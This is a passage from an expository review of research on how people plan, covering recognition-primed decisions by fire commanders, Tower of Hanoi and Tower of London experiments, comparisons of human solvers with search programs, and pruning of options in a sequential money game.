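The photographs might have encouraged people to memorise individual turns. But the researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment without photographs, in which 20 people chose between four machines. A model based on one remembered result for each machine, usually a recent one, predicted all 20 people's choices better than a model based on a running average. People may still use both methods, but tests of a model that combined them were inconclusive.

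Other experiments suggest that the setting affects which memories influence decisions. *Memory States Influence Value-Based Decisions* (Duncan and Shohamy, 2016) reports that past events influenced decisions more after people saw familiar images than after they saw new ones. *Reinstated episodic context guides sampling-based decisions for reward* reports that when people recall one choice, other choices they made in the same context also influence what they do next.

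These experiments are good evidence that a memory of one occasion can cause a choice, because the experimenters controlled which memory came to mind. But each decision was a single action with an immediate result, so nobody had to put actions in order. The reminders also changed people's choices without giving them a better reason to choose either machine. This kind of retrieval needn't include the checking and repair that CHEF does.

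### What fire commanders say they do

Experts should find it easier to retrieve useful cases because they remember many that closely resemble the current problem. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In more than 80% of these decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as typical and took an action typical for it. In fewer than 12%, the researchers found evidence that a commander had compared options side by side.

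Klein and colleagues turned these findings into the "recognition-primed decision" model. Suppose a commander recognises a basement fire and immediately thinks of sending a crew down the stairs. The commander may imagine how this would go in this building. If the stairs look likely to collapse, the commander changes the plan or drops it and thinks of another. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) stresses that experts judge options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that experience makes the first option plausible.

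If commanders do imagine an action's outcome before taking it, they are planning, even though they consider very few actions. When a commander acts immediately on a familiar pattern, the action is harder to tell apart from habit.

The evidence's main weakness is that it comes from interviews. A commander who thought of two other options and rejected them within a second might not have noticed or might not remember, so the interviews can't rule out rapid search. They also don't show whether the first option was better than one a longer search would have found. ShadowBox Training points out that strong chess players often play well at speed, but this doesn't rule out rapid search either.

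VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes the general hypothesis that expertise lets people substitute recognition for search. On this view, experts recognise a familiar type of problem and retrieve a template for its solution, while novices have to search. VanLehn adds that computer models could already reproduce the steps, timing and even eye movements of people solving puzzles, but nobody had built a comparable model of experts in fields that require a lot of knowledge. So although the hypothesis was plausible, researchers had tested it much less precisely than their theories of how people solve puzzles.

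### Errands in an unfamiliar town

Sometimes people have no past plan that fits. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth studied such a problem in *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979). They gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could finish in the day, such as collecting medicine for a dog, buying vegetables and meeting a friend for lunch. The participants thought aloud as they planned.

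People jumped between levels of detail rather than settling on an outline and then filling it in. One participant began by sorting the errands by importance, then noticed that several were close together on the map and started to work out a route. While working out the details of the route, the participant changed the broader plan. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called this "opportunistic" planning, because the planner makes whichever decision seems promising at the time, whether it concerns the whole day or the next shop.

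They explained it with a computer model in which many specialised routines share a record of the plan, called a blackboard. One routine might group nearby errands, another might choose the next stop, and a third might change the priorities. Each routine acts when something on the blackboard triggers it, and what it adds may trigger others. The plan can therefore grow from several places at once, and its parts may not fit together until late.

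The participants still relied on memory. They knew roughly how long lunch takes and why medicine matters more than a toy for the dog. But they had never run these errands in this town, so they couldn't retrieve a complete plan. They built one piece by piece, comparing a few possibilities as they went rather than going through every possible order. Thinking aloud reveals only the steps that people can put into words, so the participants may have considered more options than they mentioned. The flexible list probably encouraged some of the jumping about, since most of the errands didn't depend on one another.

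The AI pioneer Allen Newell argued that familiar and unfamiliar problems differ mainly in how much search they need. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson explains that, in Newell's view, people who know a type of problem well have learned which actions to take and no longer need to search. If something unfamiliar comes up during a routine, they move smoothly back into search.

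## Tower of Hanoi performance as disks are added

If Newell was right that unfamiliar problems need more search, a good way to watch people search is to give them an unfamiliar puzzle. Psychologists have often used the Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas devised in 1883. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom, and the aim is to rebuild the stack on another peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time, from the top of a stack, and may never put it on a smaller disk. The original puzzle had eight disks (Freiberger, 2012, *The Tower of Hanoi*), but most experiments use three to five.

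The Tower of Hanoi suits experiments because adding a disk makes the solution longer without changing the rules, and because the shortest solution is known, so experimenters can count wasted moves. Researchers have recently tested language models on it for the same reasons.

### Why each disk doubles the work

Suppose a tower of three disks stands on the left peg and has to end up on the right one. The shortest solution takes seven moves:

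1. Move the small disk to the right peg.
2. Move the medium disk to the middle peg.
3. Move the small disk to the middle peg, on top of the medium one.
4. Move the large disk to the right peg.
5. Move the small disk to the left peg.
6. Move the medium disk to the right peg.
7. Move the small disk to the right peg.

The first three moves take the two smaller disks to the spare peg, and the last three put them back on top of the large disk. The same method works for any number of disks. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Moving n − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver can keep breaking it down until only one disk is left. A method that solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it is called *recursive*.

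The fewest moves needed for n disks is M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on the spare peg, so the solver has to move the smaller tower twice. Since M(1) = 1, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1. In the legend about the puzzle, priests have 64 disks to move. At one move a second, they would need nearly 6 billion centuries, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tower Puzzle*.

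The number of possible positions also triples with each added disk. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the rules fix the order of disks on a peg, so n disks have 3^n possible positions.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 |
| 5 | 31 | 243 |
| 6 | 63 | 729 |
| 8 | 255 | 6,561 |

The branching factor is never more than three, however many disks there are, because the smallest disk can move to either of the other pegs and at most one other disk can move. In the four-disk puzzle, three options at each of 15 steps still make more than 14 million sequences. Nearly all of these revisit positions, since there are only 81, so a computer that records the positions it has visited can search this puzzle, or even the eight-disk one, in an instant. People can't keep such a record in their heads, so they need a better method.

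### What a solver has to remember

In 1975 Herbert Simon analysed several methods for solving the puzzle. They differ most in how much the solver has to remember.

The best known is "goal recursion", the method described above. Suppose there are four disks to move to the right peg. To move the largest, the solver must first get the other three to the middle peg. That requires getting the top two to the right peg, so the smallest has to go to the middle peg first. The solver has to remember this chain of unfinished goals. Welsh and Huizinga (2005) explain in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* that the solver doesn't need to look at the disks, because the next move depends only on which goal in the chain the solver has reached. Each added disk makes the chain only one goal longer but roughly doubles the number of moves.

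A solver using a "perceptual" strategy looks at the pegs, finds the largest disk that isn't yet in place and tries to clear its path. This takes less memory because the disks show what the solver has already done. But Welsh and Huizinga point out that this solver doesn't know to build a smaller tower on the spare peg and often has to guess between two legal moves.

A "move-pattern" strategy involves no goals. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. In the three-disk solution, the smallest disk goes to the right peg, then the middle, the left and the right again. Its first move is to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even. The solver only has to remember the direction and whether it's the smallest disk's turn to complete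 all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle without looking ahead.

Finally, a solver can learn the whole sequence by rote. This is easy for seven moves and difficult for 31, and it doesn't help if the disks start in a different position.

A perfect solution to a large puzzle is not good evidence of planning, because someone who knows the move pattern can produce it without planning. Even a four-disk puzzle may take a great deal of planning when someone works it out from scratch.

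### Where people go wrong with four disks

In *Error and Temporal Patterns in Tower of Hanoi Performance* (Welsh, Cicerello and colleagues, 1995), 37 adults tried a 15-move problem. Most of their errors came at the first, fifth and ninth moves. At each of these moves, the solver starts moving a two-disk tower, and the peg they choose for the smallest disk determines where the tower can go. With four disks, for example, the correct first move is to put the smallest disk on the spare peg, though it's tempting to put it straight on the target peg.

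Errors made mainly through carelessness should have been spread more evenly. People who solved the problem perfectly also slowed down more before these three moves than poor solvers did, especially before the ninth. Most participants said they had been planning when they paused, but those who said so did no better than the rest. As with the fire commanders, this is a reason to be careful with what people say about their own planning.

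Welsh and Huizinga gave 87 students 60 four-disk problems and analysed results from 81 of them. The problems needed between six and 15 moves, and students scored a point only if they solved one in the fewest possible moves at the first attempt, with no time limit. They solved about 83% of the problems that needed up to ten moves and about 61% of the longer ones. Half the students got the problems in order of length, which should have made the recursive structure easier to notice, but they did no better than those who got them in random order.

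Afterwards, the researchers asked the students how to solve the 15-move puzzle. About 80% said the largest disk should reach its peg first, and a similar share said the smaller disks had to be moved out of the way. Only 45% said the smaller disks should form a tower on the spare peg, and 32% described the whole recursive method. Mentioning the smaller tower was the best predictor of a student's score. Students who knew more of the method solved about 46 of the 60 problems, compared with 40 for the others. Even people who couldn't explain the method therefore solved most of the problems. The interviews came after the test, so knowing more may not have caused the higher scores.

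### Adding a fifth disk

The best comparison of two puzzle sizes comes from Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*. Each person had 15 minutes to solve a four-disk puzzle and then 15 minutes to solve a five-disk one. Some moved disks on a screen, while others had to imagine the moves from a still picture, though they could check the current position if they lost track. The first experiment included 129 students and the second 371 young adults recruited online. The researchers excluded people who already knew the puzzle, who made up more than a quarter of the online volunteers with complete data.

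| People who finished within 15 minutes | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Four disks, on screen | 100% | 96% |
| Four disks, imagined | 91% | 88% |
| Five disks, on screen | 93% | 87% |
| Five disks, imagined | 63% | 55% |

Adding a fifth disk made much more difference to people who had to imagine the moves. Everyone had already practised on four disks, so the comparison may understate the effect of adding a disk.

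The time limit explains some of the drop. Online participants took an average of 14 seconds per move when they imagined the five-disk puzzle, which left time for about 64 moves, only twice the minimum. Most of those who ran out of time had made about the minimum number of moves or fewer. Some of them might have finished if given half an hour.

Online participants who finished the four-disk puzzle took about 31 moves on average, roughly twice the minimum of 15, whether they saw the disks or imagined them. With five disks, the researchers estimate that people who finished by imagining the moves took roughly 14 fewer than those who used the screen. Students reported using more trial and error on screen, and more subgoals and remembered sequences when they had to imagine the moves. The people who finished in their heads may have been better solvers, but these reports suggest that people also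 planned more when they couldn't see the disks.

Hardly anyone has tested untrained people on seven or more disks, and there seems to be no study that follows their success rate as the puzzle grows from three disks to eight or ten, so any claim about exactly where people start to fail would be a guess. *Amount of material and difficulty of problem solving* (1937) was an early study of the disk puzzle, and a well-known experiment by Gagné and Smith (1962), *A study of the effects of verbalization on problem solving*, went up to six disks. In a 1998 experiment, people solved the five-disk puzzle four times and then tried eight disks. Those who had thought aloud on the smaller puzzle were better at applying its recursive structure to the larger one.

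### Monsters and globes

Even the three-disk puzzle can be very hard when it is presented as a different story. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared versions that had the same positions and moves but different stories. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) describe two of them in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*. In one, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other until each holds a globe of its own size. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster who already has a larger one. The monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the disks.

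In the other version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster can change, and it cannot be changed to the size of a globe held by an even larger monster. The monsters correspond to the disks, and the three globe sizes to the pegs.

The second kind of problem took people about twice as long as the first. The hardest version took about 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs. All the versions had the same number of positions and the same solution length, so neither can explain these differences.

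Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the difference between the versions by how much people have to hold in mind to check whether a move is legal. It's easy to compare two globes in one monster's hands, harder to compare globes held by different monsters, and harder still to imagine a globe changing size and then compare it with another. With real disks, people have less to keep in mind. Zhang and Norman's *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994) points out that nobody needs to remember the rule about taking only the top disk, because the pegs prevent people from taking any other.

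People solved these problems in two stages. At first they moved slowly and broke rules, and after most of the solution time had passed they were still as far from the goal as when they started. Then they suddenly finished, usually within about a minute. In this final stage they made a slow move followed by one or two quick ones, which suggests that they were planning two or three moves at a time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick think that remembering the rules had previously left too little working memory to plan even two moves. Their computer model, which could hold about five items in working memory, produced a similar pattern. The psychologist John Anderson instead proposes that people switch from making small improvements to working back from the goal when the relative effort of the two methods changes.

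People also do much worse when a problem with the same structure is presented in an unfamiliar form, so GPT-4's drop on the renamed Blocksworld problems is weaker evidence of mere retrieval. The comparison is inexact because the monster problems remove the physical help that disks and pegs provide, while the Blocksworld experiment changed only the words. Also, people took longer to solve the monster problems, whereas GPT-4 hardly ever solved the renamed ones.

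Solving one version of the puzzle doesn't immediately help with another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised passing objects around did no better on their first attempt at a version in which objects changed size. The practice helped only on the third attempt. Students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments also often missed the connection between two problems with the same structure.

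### How people discover a better method

People change how they solve the puzzle. In *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, Ruiz and Newell (1989) analysed transcripts of three people who thought aloud while solving the five-disk puzzle several times. All three began with "guided trial and error", in which they avoided moving the same disk twice in a row or putting a disk back on the peg it had just left.

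Two of them later discovered the recursive method. One, a woman, gave up on her first attempt, solved the puzzle on her second, and then decided to try it with one, two, three and four disks. She began using recursion at the start of the three-disk puzzle. The other, a man, discovered it during his first attempt, when the largest disk was in place and the other four formed a tower on the spare peg. Both switched to it within a single move. The third person solved the puzzle five times without discovering the method, and looked ahead only six times.

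Unlike the others, the first two had started to treat stacks of disks as towers they could move as a unit. Before this change, they could plan how to move a two-disk tower, but when they set themselves the goal of moving a larger one, they soon gave up and went back to trial and error. Ruiz and Newell suggest that people see a three-disk tower as a two-disk tower on top of another disk, and use what they already know about moving things out of the way.

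The researchers wrote a program that discovers recursion like this, but they manually added the ability to notice towers at the point where each person had shown it. So the program helps explain what happens after people notice the towers, but not why some people never do. Three people is also a very small sample, although VanLehn and several other researchers have described the same change from trial and error to recursion.

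The two solvers combined general knowledge about objects with what they noticed in the puzzle to find a method that works for any number of disks. They had no stored plan and didn't find the method by comparing long sequences of moves, so their discovery doesn't fit neatly under either retrieval or search.

People can also improve without being able to explain what they have learned. Welsh and Huizinga describe research from the 1980s in which patients with amnesia got better at the puzzle with practice, although they didn't remember seeing it. A later study found that two patients with amnesia used conscious strategies, so it's unclear how much of this improvement is automatic.

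Training can make people reliable over long sequences of moves. In 2005 Anderson and two colleagues taught people a version of the perceptual strategy and gave them five-disk problems that took 28 moves. According to *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi* (Blech, 2025), everyone could solve these problems almost without error after two days. The guessing that Welsh and Huizinga describe therefore isn't inevitable with a perceptual strategy. But this doesn't show that the people Anderson's team trained would have discovered the strategy on their own.

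However, teaching isn't always better than practice. In another experiment that Welsh and Huizinga describe, people who had learned a form of the recursive method did better than a control group, but no better than people who had explored the puzzle for themselves. The explorers couldn't explain the method as well, though.

### Three reasons for failing

Solvers may fail because they haven't found a method, because they lose track of their subgoals, or because they make a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Most of the scores reported above don't distinguish between these causes.

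The errors at the first, fifth and ninth moves seem to come from not having a method, as does many students' failure to mention the smaller tower. But people who haven't found a method may not have tried very hard. Morgan and Patrick, in *Paying the price works*, gave 36 students who were new to the puzzle a series of four-disk problems that each took at least 15 moves. One group could always see the goal position, a second had to move the mouse over it to uncover it, and a third also had to wait 2.5 seconds each time.

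The students who had to wait solved 50% of the problems perfectly, compared with 22% for those who only had to move the mouse and 13% for those who could always see the goal. They took about 18 moves on average, while the other groups took about 22 and 23. Only the students who had to wait solved more problems perfectly as they went on, and they took no longer overall. A few seconds' delay can't have made them more intelligent, so the others could probably have planned better than they did, which makes poor performance on this puzzle weak evidence of poor competence.

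But encouraging people to think harder doesn't help everyone. Blech asked some of 89 adults to explain each move before making it in a set of four-disk problems. Explaining tended to reduce the number of moves needed by people who already knew the puzzle and increase the number needed by beginners. Neither effect was clear on its own, but the two groups clearly differed in how explaining affected them. Blech suggests that explaining the moves used up memory that beginners needed to find a method.

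Solvers can also lose track of their subgoals, even when they know exactly what to do. This probably explains part of the low completion rates for imagined five-disk puzzles, where solvers had to remember the disks' positions as well as their plans. In a second experiment, Morgan and Patrick interrupted 54 students for ten seconds in the middle of a problem. Students who had to wait to see the goal needed fewer moves to finish after the interruption than those who could always see it, presumably because they had memorised more of their plan. Welsh and Huizinga mention computer models of the puzzle that do worse on longer problems when researchers weaken their memory for subgoals, much as people with frontal lobe damage do.

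The experiments reveal least about slips. The software usually blocks illegal moves, and Blech ignored attempts to make them because some were due to trouble with the mouse. A legal move in the wrong direction could be a slip or the result of a bad plan.

Slips matter more as the puzzle grows. Someone who knows a perfect method but has a 1% chance of slipping on each move would complete four disks without a mistake 86% of the time, five disks 73%, six disks 53%, and eight disks only 8%. With the disks in front of them, they could usually notice a slip, undo it and finish the puzzle, but a researcher who counted only perfect solutions might conclude that they couldn't plan beyond six disks.

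## Tower of London performance as solutions get longer

Tim Shallice published the Tower of London in 1982 to test planning in people with frontal lobe damage, who he thought had lost some of their supervisory attention. The Tower of Hanoi reveals little about search once someone has discovered its recursive method, but the Tower of London has no such method.

The puzzle has three balls of different colours and three pegs, which hold one, two and three balls. The solver sees a start and a goal position and tries to get from the start to the goal in as few moves as possible, taking one ball at a time from the top of a peg. The balls can form six patterns on the pegs, and the colours can fill each pattern in six ways, so there are only 36 positions. Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, calculate that the solver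 has an average of three legal moves in each position and that no problem needs more than eight moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi, disk size determines the order of the subgoals. Albrecht, Brüssow and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Cognitive Model for an In-Depth Analysis*, point out that the balls in the Tower of London have no such order. The solver has to work out a new order for each goal position. A stack that fits on one peg may be too tall for another, so moving two balls isn't simply a smaller version of moving three.

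### Why two five-move problems can differ

Researchers have often graded the problems by the number of moves in the shortest solution, but problems with the same number of moves can differ in difficulty. Suppose a red ball is on the tall peg, and the middle peg holds a blue ball with a yellow one on top. The goal is to have all three on the tall peg, with red at the bottom and yellow at the top. The shortest solution takes three moves. Yellow goes to the short peg, blue goes to the tall peg, and then yellow goes on top of blue. This needs more thought than a three-move problem in which every ball can go straight to its final place, because the solver has to resist moving yellow to the tall peg before blue is there.

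Psychologists describe such differences with two measures. *Search depth* is the number of preparatory moves before the first ball can go to its final place. *Goal hierarchy* is how clearly the goal position shows the order in which the balls must arrive. If all three balls end up on one peg, the bottom ball must go first, but if they end up on separate pegs, the goal position doesn't show the order.

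McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, tested 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 30 healthy people of similar age. In the first set of problems, the order of the balls was obvious and there were no misleading alternative routes. Four-move and five-move problems were equally hard. The healthy group solved 92% of the four-move problems and 94% of the five-move problems in the fewest moves.

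The second set contained only five-move problems, which, unlike those in the first set, had misleading routes. Some needed two preparatory moves before the first ball could go to its final place, and others needed only one. Both groups did clearly worse on the problems that needed two. An unclear order made the problems harder only for the people with Parkinson's disease. Since people had easily solved problems with two preparatory moves in the first set, search depth may matter mainly when there are also misleading routes.

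The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease*, Köstering, McKinlay and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the second set and estimated that 73% of the 60 participants did only moderately worse on the deeper problems, while the other 27% could hardly solve them. People with Parkinson's disease were no more likely to be in the smaller group. But each person tried only two problems of each kind, so this division is rough.

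*Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) explains a problem's difficulty by how many things the solver has to relate at the hardest step. To move a ball directly, the solver relates two things, the ball and its destination. If another ball is in the way, the solver also has to find somewhere to put that one, which makes three. If the solver has to move a ball aside, move another past it and then move the first one back, there are four, which is about as many as young adults can manage. On this account, a long series of simple steps can be easier than a short solution with one complicated step.

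### People compared with search programs

Fimbel and colleagues asked whether people's solution times grow in the same way as the work a search program has to do. They compared growth rather than speed because computers are far faster than people.

The programs start with the rules of the puzzle but no solutions. A program with unlimited memory records every position it has examined and never examines one twice, so each extra move in the solution adds about 11 steps of work. A program with limited memory stores only the sequence of moves it is currently trying. It keeps returning to the same positions by different routes, and its work grows as about 3.16 to the power N, where N is the number of moves in the solution.

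| Moves in the shortest solution | Steps with unlimited memory | Steps with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 44 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 311 |
| 6 | 69 | 989 |
| 8 | 90 | 10,010 |

Problems of the same length also differ in difficulty. Among the study's seven-move problems, the limited-memory program needed about 1,900 steps for the easiest and 3,800 for the hardest. The researchers therefore calculated a separate index for each problem by averaging 2,048 runs of a limited-memory program that explored positions in random order.

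In the first experiment, 35 healthy older adults, aged 72 on average, solved 15 problems of one to five moves with real balls and pegs. In the second, 30 younger adults, aged 23 on average, solved 35 problems of two to eight moves, five of each length. The researchers asked everyone to work out the shortest solution and carry it out as fast as possible without errors.

As solutions lengthened to five moves, both groups' average times rose at an increasing rate and correlated at 0.92 with the problem-specific index. Fimbel and colleagues conclude that newcomers search systematically with limited memory. But in the younger group, the unlimited-memory index correlated almost as strongly with the times, at 0.90, and the difference was too small to be reliable.

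The general formula for limited memory, 3.16 to the power N, fitted worse than the unlimited-memory index in both groups (0.81 against 0.86 for the older adults, and 0.80 against 0.90 for the younger). Fimbel and colleagues mistakenly report the reverse in their discussion. They did find that an exponential curve fitted the times better than a straight line, so people's times probably grew exponentially but less than tripled with each move. We would expect this slower growth if people ignored some of the legal moves.

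As solutions lengthen from five moves to eight, the program's work increases about 32 times, but the younger adults' times stayed about the same. The participants took 24.8 seconds to make 20 moves of their own choice before the test and 19.8 seconds afterwards. This faster movement can't explain the result, because eight moves at the faster pace still take longer than five at the slower one.

Fimbel and colleagues think the participants had learned *chunks*, short sequences of moves that they could reuse as a unit. For example, swapping two balls on the same peg takes four moves. Someone who has worked out how to do this can recognise when another problem needs a swap and repeat the same moves. An eight-move problem might then require only two or three decisions. If this is right, people started by searching and, within a single session, began to combine search with retrieval.

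The evidence for chunks is indirect. Part of it comes from informal observation and comments by students in earlier projects. The timings are also consistent with people planning only the order of the chunks in advance. As solutions grew beyond five moves, people took more time to make their first move, but the time they took to carry out the rest did not increase.

A more serious limitation is that everyone did the problems in order, from shortest to longest. By the time the younger adults reached their first six-move problem, they had solved 20 others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice and difficulty. A newcomer who started with eight-move problems might take a very long time.

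The researchers timed only valid trials, in which the person reached the goal without breaking a rule. They excluded just three of the 600 trials with five to eight moves, so leaving out failures can't have flattened the curve. But a trial counted as valid however many moves it took, so some people may have saved time by settling for a solution that wasn't the shortest.

### Which planning programs people resemble

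Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, compared people with a wider range of planning programs. They gave 239 people 39 problems each, drawn at random from a set of 117 that needed four to seven moves. They told 130 participants to work out a complete plan before moving, and after each problem told them whether their solution was the shortest. They asked the other 109 only to solve the problems.

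Some of the programs search until they have a complete solution. Breadth-first search examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. A* gives priority to positions that it can reach in few moves and that have few balls out of place.

Other programs choose a move without knowing the whole solution. They search a fixed number of moves ahead and take the first move toward the position with the fewest balls out of place. An adaptive version keeps searching until one first move seems clearly better than the next best, so it spends longer on difficult choices.

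The adaptive program predicted people's first moves best in both groups. The second-best program always looked a fixed number of moves ahead, four for people told to plan fully and three for the others. The programs that find a complete solution predicted first moves poorly, even for people told to plan fully.

The results for planning time, meaning the time before the first move, were less clear. Among people told to plan fully, the adaptive program again did best, but A* was close behind. Among the others, the number of pegs with balls on them at the start, which affects how many first moves are possible, predicted planning time better than any of the programs did. None of the programs gave a good account of any individual in this group. Adaptive look-ahead is the best of these models, but it explains people's performance much better when they have been told to plan.

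According to a later paper by Migacev and others, the follow-up study *Modeling Human Sequential Decision-Making in the Tower of London* (Zhang, Liu and Kulic, 2025) found that how deeply people planned varied with both the person and the problem, but mostly with the problem.

### Solving the puzzle without looking ahead

The later paper, *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026), tests AICON, a program that doesn't look ahead at all. AICON was originally a way of controlling robots. At each step it calculates which available move would most reduce the difference between the current position and the goal, makes that move, and calculates again from the new position. If a ball can't go directly to its place, the program traces what is in the way, and what is in the way of that. Each link in this chain weakens the signal that guides the choice of move, so the program struggles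 when a problem needs a lot of preparation.

Migacev and colleagues used AICON to predict how 24 problems would rank in difficulty for people. They compared it with a breadth-first search that works from the start and the goal at once. For 155 healthy people, the search predicted the ranking at least as well as AICON. AICON did better for people with Parkinson's disease, mild cognitive impairment or a stroke, but its advantage was not statistically reliable for mild cognitive impairment. The number of moves was the worst predictor for every group.

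A correct solution to one of these problems is therefore weak evidence that the solver looked ahead. The difference between the groups does suggest that healthy people do something more like search, and that people react more to what is in front of them when illness makes planning harder. But the comparison didn't include the adaptive program that best fitted healthy people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. AICON may also do some planning, since tracing a chain of obstacles back from the goal is a way of finding subgoals.

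### Planning before the first move and between moves

The time before the first move is a common measure of planning, but people can also plan as they go. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants told to plan fully waited about 11 seconds longer than the others before moving. Their first move was right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, and their solutions were 1.16 moves shorter on average. Some of this benefit may have come from learning, through the feedback, that the shortest solution mattered.

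Phillips (2001), in *Mental planning and the Tower of London task*, found that people told to make a full plan took considerably longer to plan but were no more efficient when they carried it out. A second experiment tested whether people could identify the positions that would come up partway through the best solution. Most could do so for up to two subgoals ahead, but not for three. People who were good at planning ahead were no better at solving the puzzle afterwards, perhaps because the others could make up for a poor plan once they had started.

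In *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how people plan while solving the puzzle. They gave it to 1,053 people aged 4 to 57 on a tablet that recorded the time of every tap. This let them separate the time before the first move, the time spent moving a ball, and the pause before choosing the next ball.

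When people aged 14 and over solved a five-move problem correctly, they spent 52% of their time before the first move and 21% in pauses between moves. Children aged 4 to 8 spent 35% before the first move and 34% between moves. A model in which people plan everything at the start fitted the older group's sequences of moves better, while only a model with planning along the way adequately fitted those of the youngest children.

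These times come only from correct solutions, so they don't show how people planned when they failed. The pauses also include the time it takes to find and reach for the next ball, so the 21% probably overstates how much older participants planned between moves. But a solver can also think about the next move while still making the current one, and the taps don't record that.

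## Pruning and stored values in short decision sequences

Tower of London experiments record when people pause and what they move, but reveal little about which possibilities people don't consider. To study this, researchers have used games in which each move wins or loses money. If a player passes up a large win that comes right after a large loss, they may never have considered the moves beyond the loss.

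In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers in London a game like this. The screen showed six boxes, and from each box the player could move to two others by pressing one of two keys. Every move had a fixed payoff. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140 pence, and a few caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the player's group. In each round the player started from a random box and had to make a set number of moves, from two to eight, so the longest rounds had 256 possible sequences.

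The players knew the map well. Before playing for money, they practised until they could reach a target box in a set number of moves nine times out of ten. During the game, symbols under the boxes reminded them of the payoffs. In half the rounds they had to enter their last two to four moves together, so they couldn't just react to each result.

### When people stop looking ahead

Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the players' choices. The simplest model looks all the way to the end of every sequence. It rated the option people chose above the alternative 77% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Another model has a fixed probability of stopping after each move, and counts everything beyond that point as worth nothing. This fitted better. The researchers then allowed two stopping probabilities, one after a large loss and one after any other move, and the fit improved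 again. In this model:

*apparent value of a move = its payoff + (1 − probability of stopping) × apparent value of the best next move*

In an invented example, path A pays −140, +140 and +20 pence, a total of +20, and path B pays −20, −20 and +20, a total of −20. A planner who always looks to the end chooses A. If the planner instead stops looking ahead after a large loss with probability p, and nowhere else, path A appears to be worth −140 + 160(1 − p), because the planner sees the 160 pence beyond the loss only if they keep looking. Path B still appears to be worth −20, so the planner prefers A only if p is below 0.25. Someone who stops after just a third of large losses would tend to choose the worse path.

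The same calculation works for a real choice from the game. From one of the boxes, a player with three moves left could either avoid the large loss and get −20, +20 and −20 pence, or take the large loss and then get −20 and +140 pence.

| Large loss | Total if the player accepts it | Total if the player avoids it | Accepting it looks better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 0.58 |
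| 100 | +20 | −20 | 0.33 |
| 140 | −20 | −20 | never |

People with the same tendency to stop may nearly always avoid a loss of 140 but only sometimes avoid a loss of 70. Huys and colleagues found that players in the 140 group avoided the large loss most, and the model explained this without a different stopping probability for each group.

For 40 of the 46 players, the probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. According to the model, the chance that there was no difference was about one in two million. Avoiding the loss cost the 140 group nothing, since an equally good path was always available, but the other groups avoided it even though this cost them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is a reflex. They call it "Pavlovian" and compare it to the behaviour of pigeons that keep pecking a light that signals food even when pecking it cancels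 the food. However, they analysed only 24 rounds per player, after another 24 for learning the payoffs, and people might prune less once they had lost enough money by it.

Players sometimes considered what came after a loss. In the 70 group, they usually accepted a loss at the start of a three-move round but tended to avoid the same loss two moves into a five-move round.

The evidence for pruning remained after the researchers allowed for players' dislike of losses, which might have explained their choices even if they had looked to the end. Players gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains of the same size. By comparison, a sequence that pays −20, −100 and +140 is worth +20. For it to seem as bad as it would if the player ignored the final win, the loss of 100 would have to feel like a loss of 240.

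People can also prune results because they are unlikely. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) describes an experiment in which players steered a spaceship between planets, three moves at a time. Some moves had one likely result and two unlikely ones, and players tended to leave the unlikely ones out of their planning. This is usually safer than stopping at a loss, because an unlikely result contributes little to a move's average value.

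### A stored value that gets in the way

From one box in the London game, players could either win 20 pence or pay 20 pence to move to the box from which they could win 140 pence. Players with at least two moves left paid more than 90% of the time, which was the right choice. Players with only one move left still paid about 40% of the time, which was a mistake because they then had no move left to collect the 140 pence.

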